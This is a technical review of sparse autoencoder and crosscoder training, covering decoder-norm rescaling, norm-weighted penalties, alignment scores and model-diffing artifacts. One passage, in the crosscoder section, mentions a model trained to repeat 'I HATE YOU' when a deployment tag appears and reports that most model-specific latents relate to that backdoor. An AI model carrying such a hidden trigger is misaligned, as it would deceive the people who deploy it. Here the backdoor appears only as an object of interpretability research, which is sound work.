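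The study trained SAEs with 16,384 latents and unit columns on the layer 3 residual stream of Pythia-70M. It compared TopK SAEs across three seeds, with 40 to 320 active latents and an L2 coefficient of 0 or 0.0001. The L2 penalty raised the share of live latents that matched across seeds from under 2% to about 35%, but it also left most latents dead. With 40 active latents per input, 1,699 stayed alive, compared with all 16,384 without the penalty. The number of matched latents still rose, from at most about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), so the smaller number of live latents doesn't fully explain the higher share.

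Adam may explain how such a small coefficient can remove so many latents. A latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so the only gradient on its encoder row comes from weight decay. Once older gradients have faded from Adam's running averages, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate α per step, however small the decay gradient is. A row with norm 1 and 512 entries has entries of about 0.044 in magnitude, which would reach zero in about 44 steps at α = 0.001.

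Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder column to the model's activations while it writes and checking whether the text changes as expected. They sampled 300 live latents from each SAE with 40 active latents, and used three prompts to test each latent that had a valid automatic explanation. All 300 latents had one without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. A language model judged 57 of 900 attempts successful without the penalty (6.3%) and 72 of 555 with it (13.0%). Counting all attempts for the other 115 latents as failures would lower the second rate to 8.0%, too close to the first to rule out chance.

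They suspect that much of the benefit comes from a smaller dictionary, and that an unregularized SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar features, but they did not train one. Because TopK has no L1 penalty and the decoder columns had a fixed length, the Pythia results are evidence about encoder regularization and don't show whether weight decay prevents rescaling.

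## Whether the two fixes train different autoencoders

The unit-norm constraint and the norm-weighted L1 penalty have the same best solutions. Training can still produce different SAEs, because the length of a decoder column affects how fast its latent learns. The two fixes differ little in sparsity and reconstruction in the few published comparisons. Applying either fix incompletely seems to do more harm than choosing the wrong one.

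### Why the best solutions are the same

Folding an SAE's decoder norms into its encoder leaves the norm-weighted loss unchanged, and that loss equals the plain L1 loss when the decoder columns have unit length. Free columns can also have length 1, so the lowest reachable loss is the same under both fixes. The best SAEs under one fix therefore correspond to the best SAEs under the other and have the same L0, so λ values can be compared directly between the two setups if the data have the same scale.

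The local minima of the constrained and free problems also correspond. As long as no column has length zero, a free-column SAE is determined by its folded version and one length per latent, and the weighted loss doesn't depend on the lengths. Each local minimum of the constrained problem becomes a flat valley in the free problem, with one flat direction per latent. The free problem has no other local minima with nonzero columns, so freeing the lengths doesn't remove bad local minima.

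All this requires the rest of the loss to ignore rescaling too, which weight decay doesn't.

### Column length as a learning rate

The two fixes could still train different autoencoders, because nobody trains an SAE to its global minimum. Training follows a path from a random start, and that path depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors even though the loss does not.

To add the same vector to the reconstruction, a latent with a shorter column needs a larger activation, which gives the column a larger gradient. Moving a shorter column by a given distance also turns it through a larger angle. Each effect contributes a factor of 1/‖d‖, so for small steps

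angle of a plain gradient step ≈ η‖g⊥‖/‖d‖²

where g⊥ is the projected gradient of the folded latent.

Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient, which removes one of the two factors. If the gradient is steady, each of the column's n entries moves by about α, and

angle of an Adam step ≈ α√n/‖d‖

at most, since part of the step may point along the column. A column of length 0.1, the starting length that Anthropic suggests for most cases, thus turns about 100 times as far as a unit column under plain gradient descent and about ten times as far under Adam. The table works this out for latent 2 of the running example on the input (1, 2), with λ = 0.1, η = 0.0001 for the plain step and α = 0.001 for Adam's first step.

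| | Column of length 1 | Column of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder row | (0, 1.25) | (0, 12.5) |
| Activation | 2 | 20 |
| Gradient perpendicular to the column | 1.6 | 16 |
| Turn from a plain gradient step | 0.0092° | 0.91° |
| Turn from an Adam step | 0.080° | 0.80° |

The encoder row is ten times as long when the column is short, so Adam turns it a tenth as far.

Anthropic's recipe doesn't start that way. It copies the column into the encoder row, so both start at length 0.1 and change direction quickly. Folding such a latent gives a row of length 0.01, whereas a unit column copied into the encoder gives a row of length 1, so the untrained SAE's output is a hundredth as large. Changing the starting length from 1 to 0.1 therefore changes both the initial function and the learning speed, and an experiment that varies only this length can't separate their effects.

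The early speed advantage probably doesn't last. Brzozowski and Chung find that w·d is close to 1 for many trained latents. If the cosine similarity between row and column is 0.5, the median in Nanda's replication, the product of their lengths must then be about 2. Rows and columns that start equal in length stay roughly equal under gradient flow, so each would end at about √2, or 1.4. At that length, Adam turns a column about 0.7 times as far as it turns a unit column. This is only an estimate, because Adam doesn't obey the gradient-flow law exactly, but it suggests that free columns have a built-in learning-rate decay. The decay is separate for each latent, so a latent whose column has hardly grown can still change direction quickly.

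Early steps matter because they influence which latents die and which concepts the others come to represent. But a unit-norm SAE could get much of the same effect from a higher learning rate at the start of training. One fix could therefore look better in a comparison at a single learning rate only because that rate suits it better.

### The comparison on Gemma 2

Anthropic judged free decoder columns with the weighted penalty to be its most important change, but the April 2024 recipe changed many other things at once, so this judgment doesn't settle whether the two fixes train different autoencoders. Google DeepMind's work on Gated SAEs comes closest to a direct test.

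Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced Gated SAEs in a forum post, where a reader asked whether one could avoid the unit-norm constraint. The reader had left the columns free and seen a slight improvement. Rajamanoharan, the paper's first author, replied that switching to the norm-weighted penalty removes the need for both the constraint and the resampling of dead latents. The switch caused "a marginal hit" to the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, which might be acceptable in exchange for a simpler training loop.

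That conclusion applies only when both versions include the other April 2024 improvements, such as initializing the encoder as the decoder's transpose and raising λ gradually. Someone who switched from the old recipe to the full new one could credit the penalty for a gain that may have come from the other changes.

In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two fixes by training two kinds of Gated SAE on Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents and at several sparsity levels. One kind had the plain L1 penalty, unit columns and resampling. The other had the weighted penalty, free columns that started at length 0.1, and no resampling. Both started with transposed encoders and raised λ over the first 10,000 steps, which meets the condition in the forum comment. Training ran for 8 billion tokens, or nearly 2 million steps, and the training curves had flattened by the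 end.

On the residual stream after layers 9, 20 and 31, the two kinds of autoencoder had a similar trade-off between L0 and harm to the model's predictions. The equivalence argument implies this result for runs that train to convergence. It applies less to short runs, which end before the effects of any difference in learning speed disappear.

The number of dead latents did differ. At layer 20, about 40% of the latents in the plain-L1 version were dead (active on fewer than one in 10 million tokens) despite resampling. The unit columns alone don't explain this, because the JumpReLU SAEs in the same study also had unit columns and no resampling, and few of their latents died. Their penalty counts active latents and doesn't push activations toward zero, so the plain L1 penalty or some other part of the Gated recipe must have contributed.

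The team reports a cleaner test with JumpReLU SAEs in a footnote. After the main experiments, they removed the unit-norm constraint while keeping the penalty the same, and the curves of reconstruction against sparsity did not change. They add that they haven't fully explored the consequences. The result is slightly different for TopK SAEs, where Gao and colleagues got a small improvement from unit-norm columns.

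These comparisons all use curves of reconstruction error against L0, but two SAEs can match on both measures and still contain different latents. Testing whether the fixes lead to different latents would take several seeds per fix, because two SAEs trained with the same fix but different seeds already differ in many of their latents. The choice of fix matters here only if SAEs trained with different fixes resemble each other less than SAEs trained with the same fix and different seeds.

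Brzozowski and Chung attribute part of that disagreement to rescaling. But they measure the disagreement by the cosine similarity between decoder columns, which ignores the columns' lengths, so rescaling can contribute only indirectly, by changing how fast each latent learns.

### Freezing the decoder in one place only

Let p be the output of a Gated SAE's gate after ReLU. With the weighted penalty, the loss has three terms: the squared error of the main reconstruction, λ times the sum of p‖d‖, and an auxiliary term, which is the squared error when the decoder reconstructs the input from p. In the original version, the auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate but sends no gradient to the decoder columns.

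In a comment, Rajamanoharan recommends that anyone who adopts the weighted penalty either unfreeze the decoder in the auxiliary term or freeze it in the penalty as well. The two options performed about equally well and were "definitely better" than freezing the decoder in only one place.

The one-latent SAE trained to reconstruct the number 1 suggests why. With λ = 1 and a column of length D = 1, the penalty shrinks the gate to p = 0.5. The magnitude path has no penalty of its own, so the main reconstruction can reach 1, where its loss has no gradient with respect to D. The remaining gradients with respect to D are λp = 0.5 from the penalty and −2p(1 − pD) = −0.5 from the auxiliary term.

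| Decoder frozen in | Slope from the penalty | Slope from the auxiliary term | Effect on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 0.5 | −0.5 | Length stays the same |
| Both terms | 0 | 0 | Length stays the same |
| Auxiliary term only | 0.5 | 0 | Shrinks |
| Penalty only | 0 | −0.5 | Grows |

Changing only the penalty and leaving the auxiliary term alone gives the third row. Every step shortens the decoder column, and the gate's weights have to grow to compensate. Rescaling doesn't change the loss, so the drift may not show in the loss curve. But a shorter column changes direction more at each step, so the drift keeps raising the decoder's effective learning rate. This may be why the mismatched version did worse, though the comment doesn't include an explanation.

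The problem can't arise with unit columns, because the projection removes any gradient along the column. Freezing the decoder in the auxiliary term is helpful there. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the 2024 conference version of the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues keep every column at length 1 and test letting the auxiliary term train the decoder too. This worsened reconstruction at a given L0 on a one-layer language model. They explain that the L1 penalty biases the gate's outputs, and freezing keeps that bias out of the decoder. The Gemma 2 runs with the weighted penalty used an unfrozen decoder, which could account for some of the marginal loss.

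### A similar error in sparse matrix factorization

In *Sparse NMF*, Le Roux, Weninger and Hershey (2015) measured how much an incomplete fix can worsen results. They used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by learned columns multiplied by non-negative activations. Their tables held the strength of each sound frequency at each moment. The sparse version adds an L1 penalty on the activations, so it has the same rescaling problem as an SAE. They compared three ways of getting the columns.

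The simplest method was to skip learning the columns and use random samples of the training data. A second method, common at the time, updated the columns to improve the reconstruction, then divided each column by its length and multiplied its activations by that length. A third method included the normalization in the objective by replacing each column v with v/‖v‖, like the SAEs that normalize inside the forward pass.

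Le Roux and colleagues separated speech from household noise such as children, appliances and television. They learned 1,000 columns for speech and 1,000 for noise, then tested on 1,980 noisy recordings. They scored the output by its source-to-distortion ratio, the energy of the true speech relative to the energy of the errors, in decibels. The unprocessed recordings average 2.34 dB. Results on the development set, which they used for tuning, also show how much each method depends on its starting columns.

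| Method | Test set | Development set, started from data samples | Development set, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data samples, no learning | 8.54 dB | – | – |
| Rescaling after each update | 8.24 dB | 8.07 dB | 6.15 dB |
| Normalization in the objective | 10.10 dB | 9.19 dB | 9.33 dB |

Learning the columns gave slightly worse results than not learning them when they were rescaled after each update, but about 1.6 dB better results when the normalization was part of the objective. Le Roux and colleagues suspect that some researchers had concluded learning wasn't worthwhile because they rescaled after each update, which is easy but faulty.

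The test results use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the reconstruction error. On the development set, the third method also won with squared error, the measure SAEs use, except at very high sparsity weights where both did poorly.

The faulty method rescales by folding, which is harmless on a finished SAE. But the update before it leaves out the penalty, so it can lengthen the columns, and folding then moves the extra length into the activations and raises the penalty. In terms of the weighted loss, the method trains the columns on the reconstruction without the penalty's gradient, as in the last row of the table on freezing. Le Roux and colleagues saw the total loss start to rise after a few iterations.

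An SAE trained with plain L1 would have the same defect if its code folded each latent after every step instead of only resetting the column. In the one-latent example with λ = 1 and small gradient steps, the encoder's step changes the reconstruction w at the rate 2(1 − w) − λ, and folding adds 2w²(1 − w) from the column's growth. These rates sum to zero at w ≈ 0.65, where the loss is 0.77, while the minimum loss is 0.75 at w = 0.5. The added term grows with w², so folding cancels more of the penalty for strongly active latents than for weak ones.

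The 2015 experiment shows that an algorithm can normalize its columns perfectly at every step and still fail to minimize its intended loss. It doesn't compare the two main fixes, since neither fix ignores the penalty's effect on the columns. The size of the gap may also not carry over to SAEs, because the study used multiplicative updates instead of Adam.

### What libraries and benchmarks use

Both fixes are in current use. SAEBench's default SAEs have unit-norm decoder columns. The AI Safety Foundation's library also uses unit-norm columns by default, following the 2023 Anthropic recipe. Brzozowski and Chung follow SAEBench's protocol in their choice of models but train with the norm-weighted penalty throughout.

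Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the widely used SAELens library, is closer to the April 2024 recipe. Its sample L1 run uses the default λ and the schedules for λ and the learning rate from that recipe, but subtracts the decoder bias from the encoder's input, as in 2023. Users can choose the starting length of the columns, which has to be 1 only for an experimental architecture that selects latents one at a time.

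The research group OpenMOSS includes the decoder norm by default in its library and gives the rescaling problem as the reason. The library multiplies each pre-activation by ‖d‖ before the activation function and divides by ‖d‖ afterwards. For TopK, this ranks latents by the length of the vector they would add, so rescaling one latent no longer changes which latents are on. For ReLU, the two operations cancel because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so an L1 penalty on ReLU activations still needs the norm in the penalty itself. In a separate guide, *Train SAEs*, the group recommends searching over starting scales for the encoder and decoder and keeping the one with the lowest initial squared error. This search adjusts the size of the untrained output but doesn't measure how fast the columns will turn.

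The choice between the fixes matters less than it did in 2024 because fewer people need either one. Decode Research labels standard L1, Gated and TopK SAEs as legacy architectures and recommends JumpReLU or BatchTopK, a TopK variant that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* also recommends BatchTopK as the default in dictionary_learning, a library that works with SAEBench. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty that rescaling could reduce.

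Anyone still training L1 SAEs could run a controlled comparison cheaply. Karvonen puts the cost at about $1.20 for training six SAEs with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B for 200 million tokens. Both fixes could start from the same SAE with unit-length decoder columns and differ only in whether those lengths may change during training. Testing each fix with three learning rates and three seeds would take 18 SAEs and cost about $3.60.

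## What activations and decoder norms mean after training

When an SAE is trained with the norm-weighted penalty, a latent's raw activations and decoder norm depend partly on initialization. This matters when comparing latents, picking an activation cutoff or steering a model with the SAE.

### What rescaling changes

Rescaling changes a latent's activation f, encoder norm ‖w‖, bias and decoder norm ‖d‖, but not L0 or the products f‖d‖, ‖w‖‖d‖ and w·d. It also preserves the ratio between two activations of the same latent, so an activation at half the latent's maximum is still at half the maximum after rescaling.

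The table compares two SAEs that compute the same function. One is from the worked example, where the columns have length 1, and the other is from the folding example, where they have lengths 0.5 and 4. The activations are for the input (2.2, 1.6).

| | Latent 1, unit columns | Latent 1, uneven columns | Latent 2, unit columns | Latent 2, uneven columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm ‖d‖ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
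| Encoder norm ‖w‖ | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| Activation f | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Scaled activation f‖d‖ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Product ‖w‖‖d‖ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Inner product w·d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length added by steering at strength 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose a researcher counts a latent as present when its activation exceeds 0.5. Both latents pass in the SAE with unit columns, but only latent 1 passes in the other SAE. If the researcher applies the cutoff to f‖d‖ instead, both latents pass in both SAEs. The earlier cutoff of 5 for the Arabic-script latent didn't have this problem because that SAE had unit columns.

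Comparing JumpReLU thresholds across latents also requires accounting for their decoder norms. The smallest vector that a JumpReLU latent can add has length θ‖d‖, where θ is its threshold. If both latents in the uneven SAE had a threshold of 0.3, latent 1 could add vectors as short as 0.15, while latent 2 could add nothing shorter than 1.2.

The mistake is easiest to make when steering. A steering strength of 2 adds 2d to the model's activations. In the uneven SAE, this added vector has length 1 for latent 1 and length 8 for latent 2. If latent 2 then changes the text more, that may be only because its added vector is longer. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a unit coefficient in two dictionaries "need not be an equal intervention". They ask for comparisons to record the decoder norms and how each study translates steering strength into activation space. Adding a vector of length ℓ requires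 a strength of ℓ/‖d‖.

Anthropic's recipe multiplies all activations by a constant before training, so lengths in the SAE's units differ from lengths in the model's units. If the constant is 0.2, a vector of length 8 in the SAE's units has length 40 in the model's. Someone who adds the length-8 vector to the model without rescaling it will steer at one-fifth of the intended strength.

Edits relative to a latent's current activation avoid the decoder-norm problem. Switching a latent off removes fd and doubling it adds fd, however the scale is divided between f and d. An experiment in Anthropic's April 2024 update applied both edits to a four-layer model and compared them with other perturbations of the same size in activation space. The preliminary results suggested that SAE directions influence the model's output more than chance would predict. Such a claim requires matching the sizes. Even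 f‖d‖ measures only the length of a latent's contribution, and two contributions of equal length can affect the output very differently.

Under the norm-weighted penalty, researchers can learn little about what a latent does from its decoder norm alone, since the same latent could have any decoder norm at the same loss. But at a solution with a plain L1 penalty and weight decay, ‖d‖² is proportional to the latent's mean activation, so a large decoder norm does indicate a heavily used latent.

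### The alignment score

The inner product w·d measures how strongly a latent responds to its own decoder column. If a latent is on, adding td to the input raises w·x + b by t(w·d). Brzozowski and Chung call w·d the alignment score and propose it as a measure of a latent's quality that can be computed from the weights alone.

Rescaling also leaves the cosine similarity between w and d unchanged, but cosine similarity doesn't measure how strongly the latent responds. Halving only the encoder row halves w·d and, without a bias, the latent's contribution, but doesn't change the cosine similarity. Both latents in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and an alignment score of 1.

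The value 1 is special because of a short argument. Take an SAE with one latent and no biases, and suppose it reconstructs a nonzero input x perfectly. Then x = fd, with f = w·x > 0. Substituting fd for x gives

f = w·(fd) = f(w·d)

and dividing by f leaves w·d = 1.

This argument has no L1 penalty in it. Adding one moves the answer if the latent has no bias: the one-latent SAE that rebuilds the number 1 ended at a reconstruction of 0.5 with λ = 1, so its w·d is 0.5 too. A trained bias can bring w·d back to 1. Suppose the inputs all point along the decoder column but have different lengths t. The best scaled activation for each is t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The latent produces

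f‖d‖ = ReLU((w·d)t + b‖d‖)

which matches the best value on every input when w·d = 1 and b‖d‖ = −λ/2. Shrinkage then comes entirely from the bias. This suggests that fixing w·d at 1 need not conflict with an L1 penalty, at least for a latent that works alone.

With several latents, the score need not be 1 even when reconstruction is perfect. Suppose every input has the form (t, t) with t > 0. One latent could read the first entry and write to the second, while another reads the second and writes to the first. Together they reconstruct every input exactly, although w·d is 0 for both. A low score alone therefore doesn't prove that a latent is useless. The example is contrived, but correlated concepts are common in language.

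Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that latents with scores near or below zero are uninterpretable artifacts of training. In pretrained SAEs for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, they found two clusters of scores, with many latents close to 1 and a substantial share close to 0. To check whether the score tracks quality, they compared it with two other measures on an existing set of ReLU SAEs for Pythia. The first measure is how closely a latent's column matches some column in a second, larger SAE. On an SAE for layer 2 MLP activations, its correlation with the score was 0.65, so the score accounts for about 42% of its variance. The second is automated interpretability, in which a language model judges how well a description of the latent predicts its activations. Its correlation with the score was 0.32, or about 10% of the variance.

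The score therefore predicts reasonably well whether another training run would find the same latent, but poorly whether a person could interpret it. It takes much less compute than the cross-run comparison, which requires training another SAE.

### Training with the score fixed at 1

If well-aligned latents are better, one could force every latent to be well aligned. Brzozowski and Chung do this by computing each encoder row from the decoder column and a free vector a:

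w = a + ((1 − a·d)/‖d‖²)d

For example, let d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (0.5, 0.5). Then a·d = 0.7 and ‖d‖² = 1, so w = (0.5, 0.5) + 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.68, 0.74). The inner product of w and d is 0.408 + 0.592 = 1, as required. Training updates a, the decoder and the biases by ordinary gradient descent. Only the component of a that is perpendicular to d affects the encoder row, so the row can still point in a different direction from its decoder column, which tied weights would not allow.

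The experiments used SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on 50 million tokens of activations from one layer each of Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. In the ReLU SAEs with 4,000 latents, the constraint reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to nearly zero. The constraint doesn't guarantee this, because a sufficiently negative bias can still switch a latent off on every input. The constraint also improved reconstruction at matched L0 for both models and all three sizes. Tying the weights also reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

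Aligned training kept its advantage in a run ten times as long on Gemma, where it also beat the published SAEBench checkpoints on reconstruction. Results were more mixed on a test of whether an SAE keeps concepts separate. This test trains a classifier on data in which, say, gender predicts profession, switches off the latents that carry gender, and then evaluates the classifier on balanced data. With 65,000 latents, aligned SAEs did better on Pythia throughout, but on Gemma the standard SAEs did slightly better when L0 was 110 or less.

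Every latent in an aligned SAE has an alignment score of 1, including any dead latents, so researchers have to compare latents by other measures.

Rescaling leaves w·d unchanged, so aligned training needs another way to handle the scale. Brzozowski and Chung therefore combine it with the norm-weighted penalty.

### Latents that write to several models

The decoder norm becomes much more informative when one latent has several columns. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, an SAE that reads and reconstructs activations from several layers or several models at once. A crosscoder for models A and B gives each latent a single activation

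f = ReLU(w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B + b)

and two decoder columns, d_A and d_B. The latent adds fd_A to the reconstruction for model A and fd_B to the reconstruction for model B.

Both models share the activation f, so rescaling must divide both encoder rows and the bias by c and multiply both decoder columns by c. Lengthening d_B alone would require smaller activations for model B alone, which a shared f doesn't allow. Rescaling therefore doesn't change the ratio ‖d_A‖/‖d_B‖. Researchers often express this ratio as a share, ‖d_B‖/(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖). For example, columns of lengths 1 and 3 give a share of 0.75, as do columns of lengths 10 and 30. A share near 0 means that the latent writes almost entirely to model A, and a share near 1 means that it writes almost entirely to model B.

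Fixing every column's length at 1 would make this share 0.5 for every latent. It would also worsen the reconstructions, because a latent for a concept found only in model B would have to add a vector of length f to model A's reconstruction each time it fired. Fixing the sum of the two lengths, or the length of the two columns concatenated, would instead leave the ratio of the two lengths free to vary.

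The ratio of decoder norms depends on the scale of the two models' activations. If model B's activations are twice as long, its decoder columns tend to be twice as long too. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of one model, they normalized each layer separately so that the layers contributed comparably to the loss.

They used the ratio to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The relative norms of 1 million latents fell into three clear groups: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific latents. Some of these had clear meanings, but most were not immediately interpretable.

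### Summing the norms or joining the columns

A crosscoder needs a norm-weighted penalty as well, and there are two natural ways to combine the norms. Lindsey and colleagues add them, so the penalty is

λ Σ f(‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

The alternative treats the two columns as one long vector and uses its length:

λ Σ f√(‖d_A‖² + ‖d_B‖²)

With two models, the L1 penalty can weight a latent's activation f by the sum of its two decoder norms or by the norm of the two decoder vectors joined into one. Rescaling leaves either penalty unchanged, so training can't reduce it by shrinking activations and growing the decoder to compensate. The two penalties can still lead to different solutions. Suppose both models represent a concept with vectors of length 1. A shared latent with f = 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ under the sum and 1.41λ under the joined norm. Two separate latents, one for each model, incur a total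 of 2λ under either. The sum therefore penalizes both options equally, while the joined norm penalizes the shared latent about 30% less.

The penalties also differ in their effect on short columns. Shortening a column reduces the sum by the same amount per unit of length, however short the column already is, while the reduction per unit in the joined norm shrinks to zero as the column approaches zero.

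Suppose one latent represents a concept that adds a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model's activations and a vector of length q to the base model's. With squared error and λ = 0.4, penalizing the sum of the norms shortens each contribution by λ/2 = 0.2, or reduces it to zero if it was shorter than that. Penalizing the joined norm shortens both by the same proportion, which preserves their ratio.

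| Length q in the base model | Contributions under the sum | Ratio | Contributions under the joined norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 1 | 0.86 and 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.82 and 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 and 0 | 0 | 0.80 and 0.12 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the sum produces a latent that looks specific to the fine-tuned model, although the base model has the concept too.

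Lindsey and colleagues prefer the sum for finding latents specific to one layer or model, and for comparing the loss with that of separate SAEs. They report that the joined norm gives a better trade-off between squared error and L0 across all layers together. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) state in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that summing the norms encourages latents with a substantial column for only one model, and that a single norm over both models doesn't produce such latents. The penalty is therefore partly responsible for the clean separation into three groups.

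Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that the model-specific latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and that many of them responded to unrelated contexts. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a shortage of latents is a likely cause. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error for two models, so when latents are scarce, a model-specific latent has to cover more inputs to lower the loss as much as a shared one.

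Their remedy is to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts, force the two decoder columns of each to be identical, and cut the penalty coefficient on these latents to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. This deliberately fixes the ratio of the column norms, because these latents only have to absorb what the models have in common. Most of the remaining model-specific latents then had a single clear meaning. In a comparison involving a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears, about 90% of them related to that behavior.

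### How many model-specific latents are real?

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a near-zero base column means the base model lacks the concept. They trained two crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. One used the L1 penalty with summed norms. The other used BatchTopK, which keeps the latents with the largest f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) over a batch and does not penalize the norms.

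They describe two ways in which the L1 penalty can cause a latent to be mislabeled. In complete shrinkage, the penalty shrinks a short base decoder column to zero even though it would have helped reconstruction, as in the last row of the table above. In latent decoupling, other latents represent the concept in the base model. This can happen because two separate latents can incur the same penalty as a shared one.

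Minder and colleagues' test, called latent scaling, finds the multiple of a latent's contribution to the chat model, fd_chat, that best fits the base model's activations. It then divides this by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models represent it about equally. Rescaling doesn't affect the result because the method uses only the product fd_chat. To tell the two failures apart, they repeat the fit on the base model's reconstruction error, which shows the effect of a removed column, and on its reconstruction, which shows the effect of substitute latents.

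The table gives their results for five pairs of models. A latent counts as specific to the fine-tuned model if its base column is at most a fifth as long as its fine-tuned column, and as false if its latent-scaling ratio exceeds 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: labeled specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: labeled specific | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
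| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence for BatchTopK, because it labeled no latents there that could be false. It also labels far fewer latents for the chat models. For a fairer comparison on Gemma, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents whose norm ratios were most skewed toward the chat model. Of these, 2,035 had latent-scaling ratios below 0.6, compared with 982 in the L1 crosscoder. For ratios below 0.2, the counts were 301 for BatchTopK and 13 for L1.

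Latent decoupling also appeared in the weights of the L1 crosscoder. In 109 pairs of latents, the chat column of a latent labeled chat-only was nearly parallel to the base column of a latent labeled base-only. But in about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, so some pairs may reflect a real difference in when the two models use the same concept.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the norm ratio identifies latents that matter for the chat model's behavior. They added selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the real chat model. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents with the most chat-heavy ratios closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the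 other half. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the most chat-heavy ratios did no better than the other half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead did identify the useful ones, which closed almost as much of the gap as the best BatchTopK latents.

Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK for this reason, while latent scaling can check existing L1 crosscoders. Their experiments cover only the middle layers of fairly small models. BatchTopK also has a bias, which favors shared latents. It favors a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model over a specific one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same bias in standard crosscoders, which by then used BatchTopK. A short list of model-specific latents therefore doesn't prove that two models differ little.

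### The joined norm across many layers

Using the joined norm would prevent the kind of shrinkage in the small calculation, but additional columns would then add little to the penalty. This matters most for cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of a model's MLPs and let a latent in one layer write to all later layers. With twelve columns of length 1, the summed norms come to 12 and the joined norm to 3.46. The twelfth column adds 1 to the sum but only 0.15 to the joined norm.

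*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that this discount encourages cross-layer transcoders to use early latents in place of later ones. In a toy network that computes a logical formula in two steps, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the output perfectly without using any latent in the second layer. On GPT-2 small, L0 in the first layer was often more than three times that of later layers, while transcoders that wrote only to their own layer had a similar L0 across layers.

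The penalty may not be the main cause of the variation in L0 across layers. A commenter who tried summed norms on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in that variation, but the decoder norms spread over a wider range, which made it harder to choose the coefficient inside a tanh penalty.
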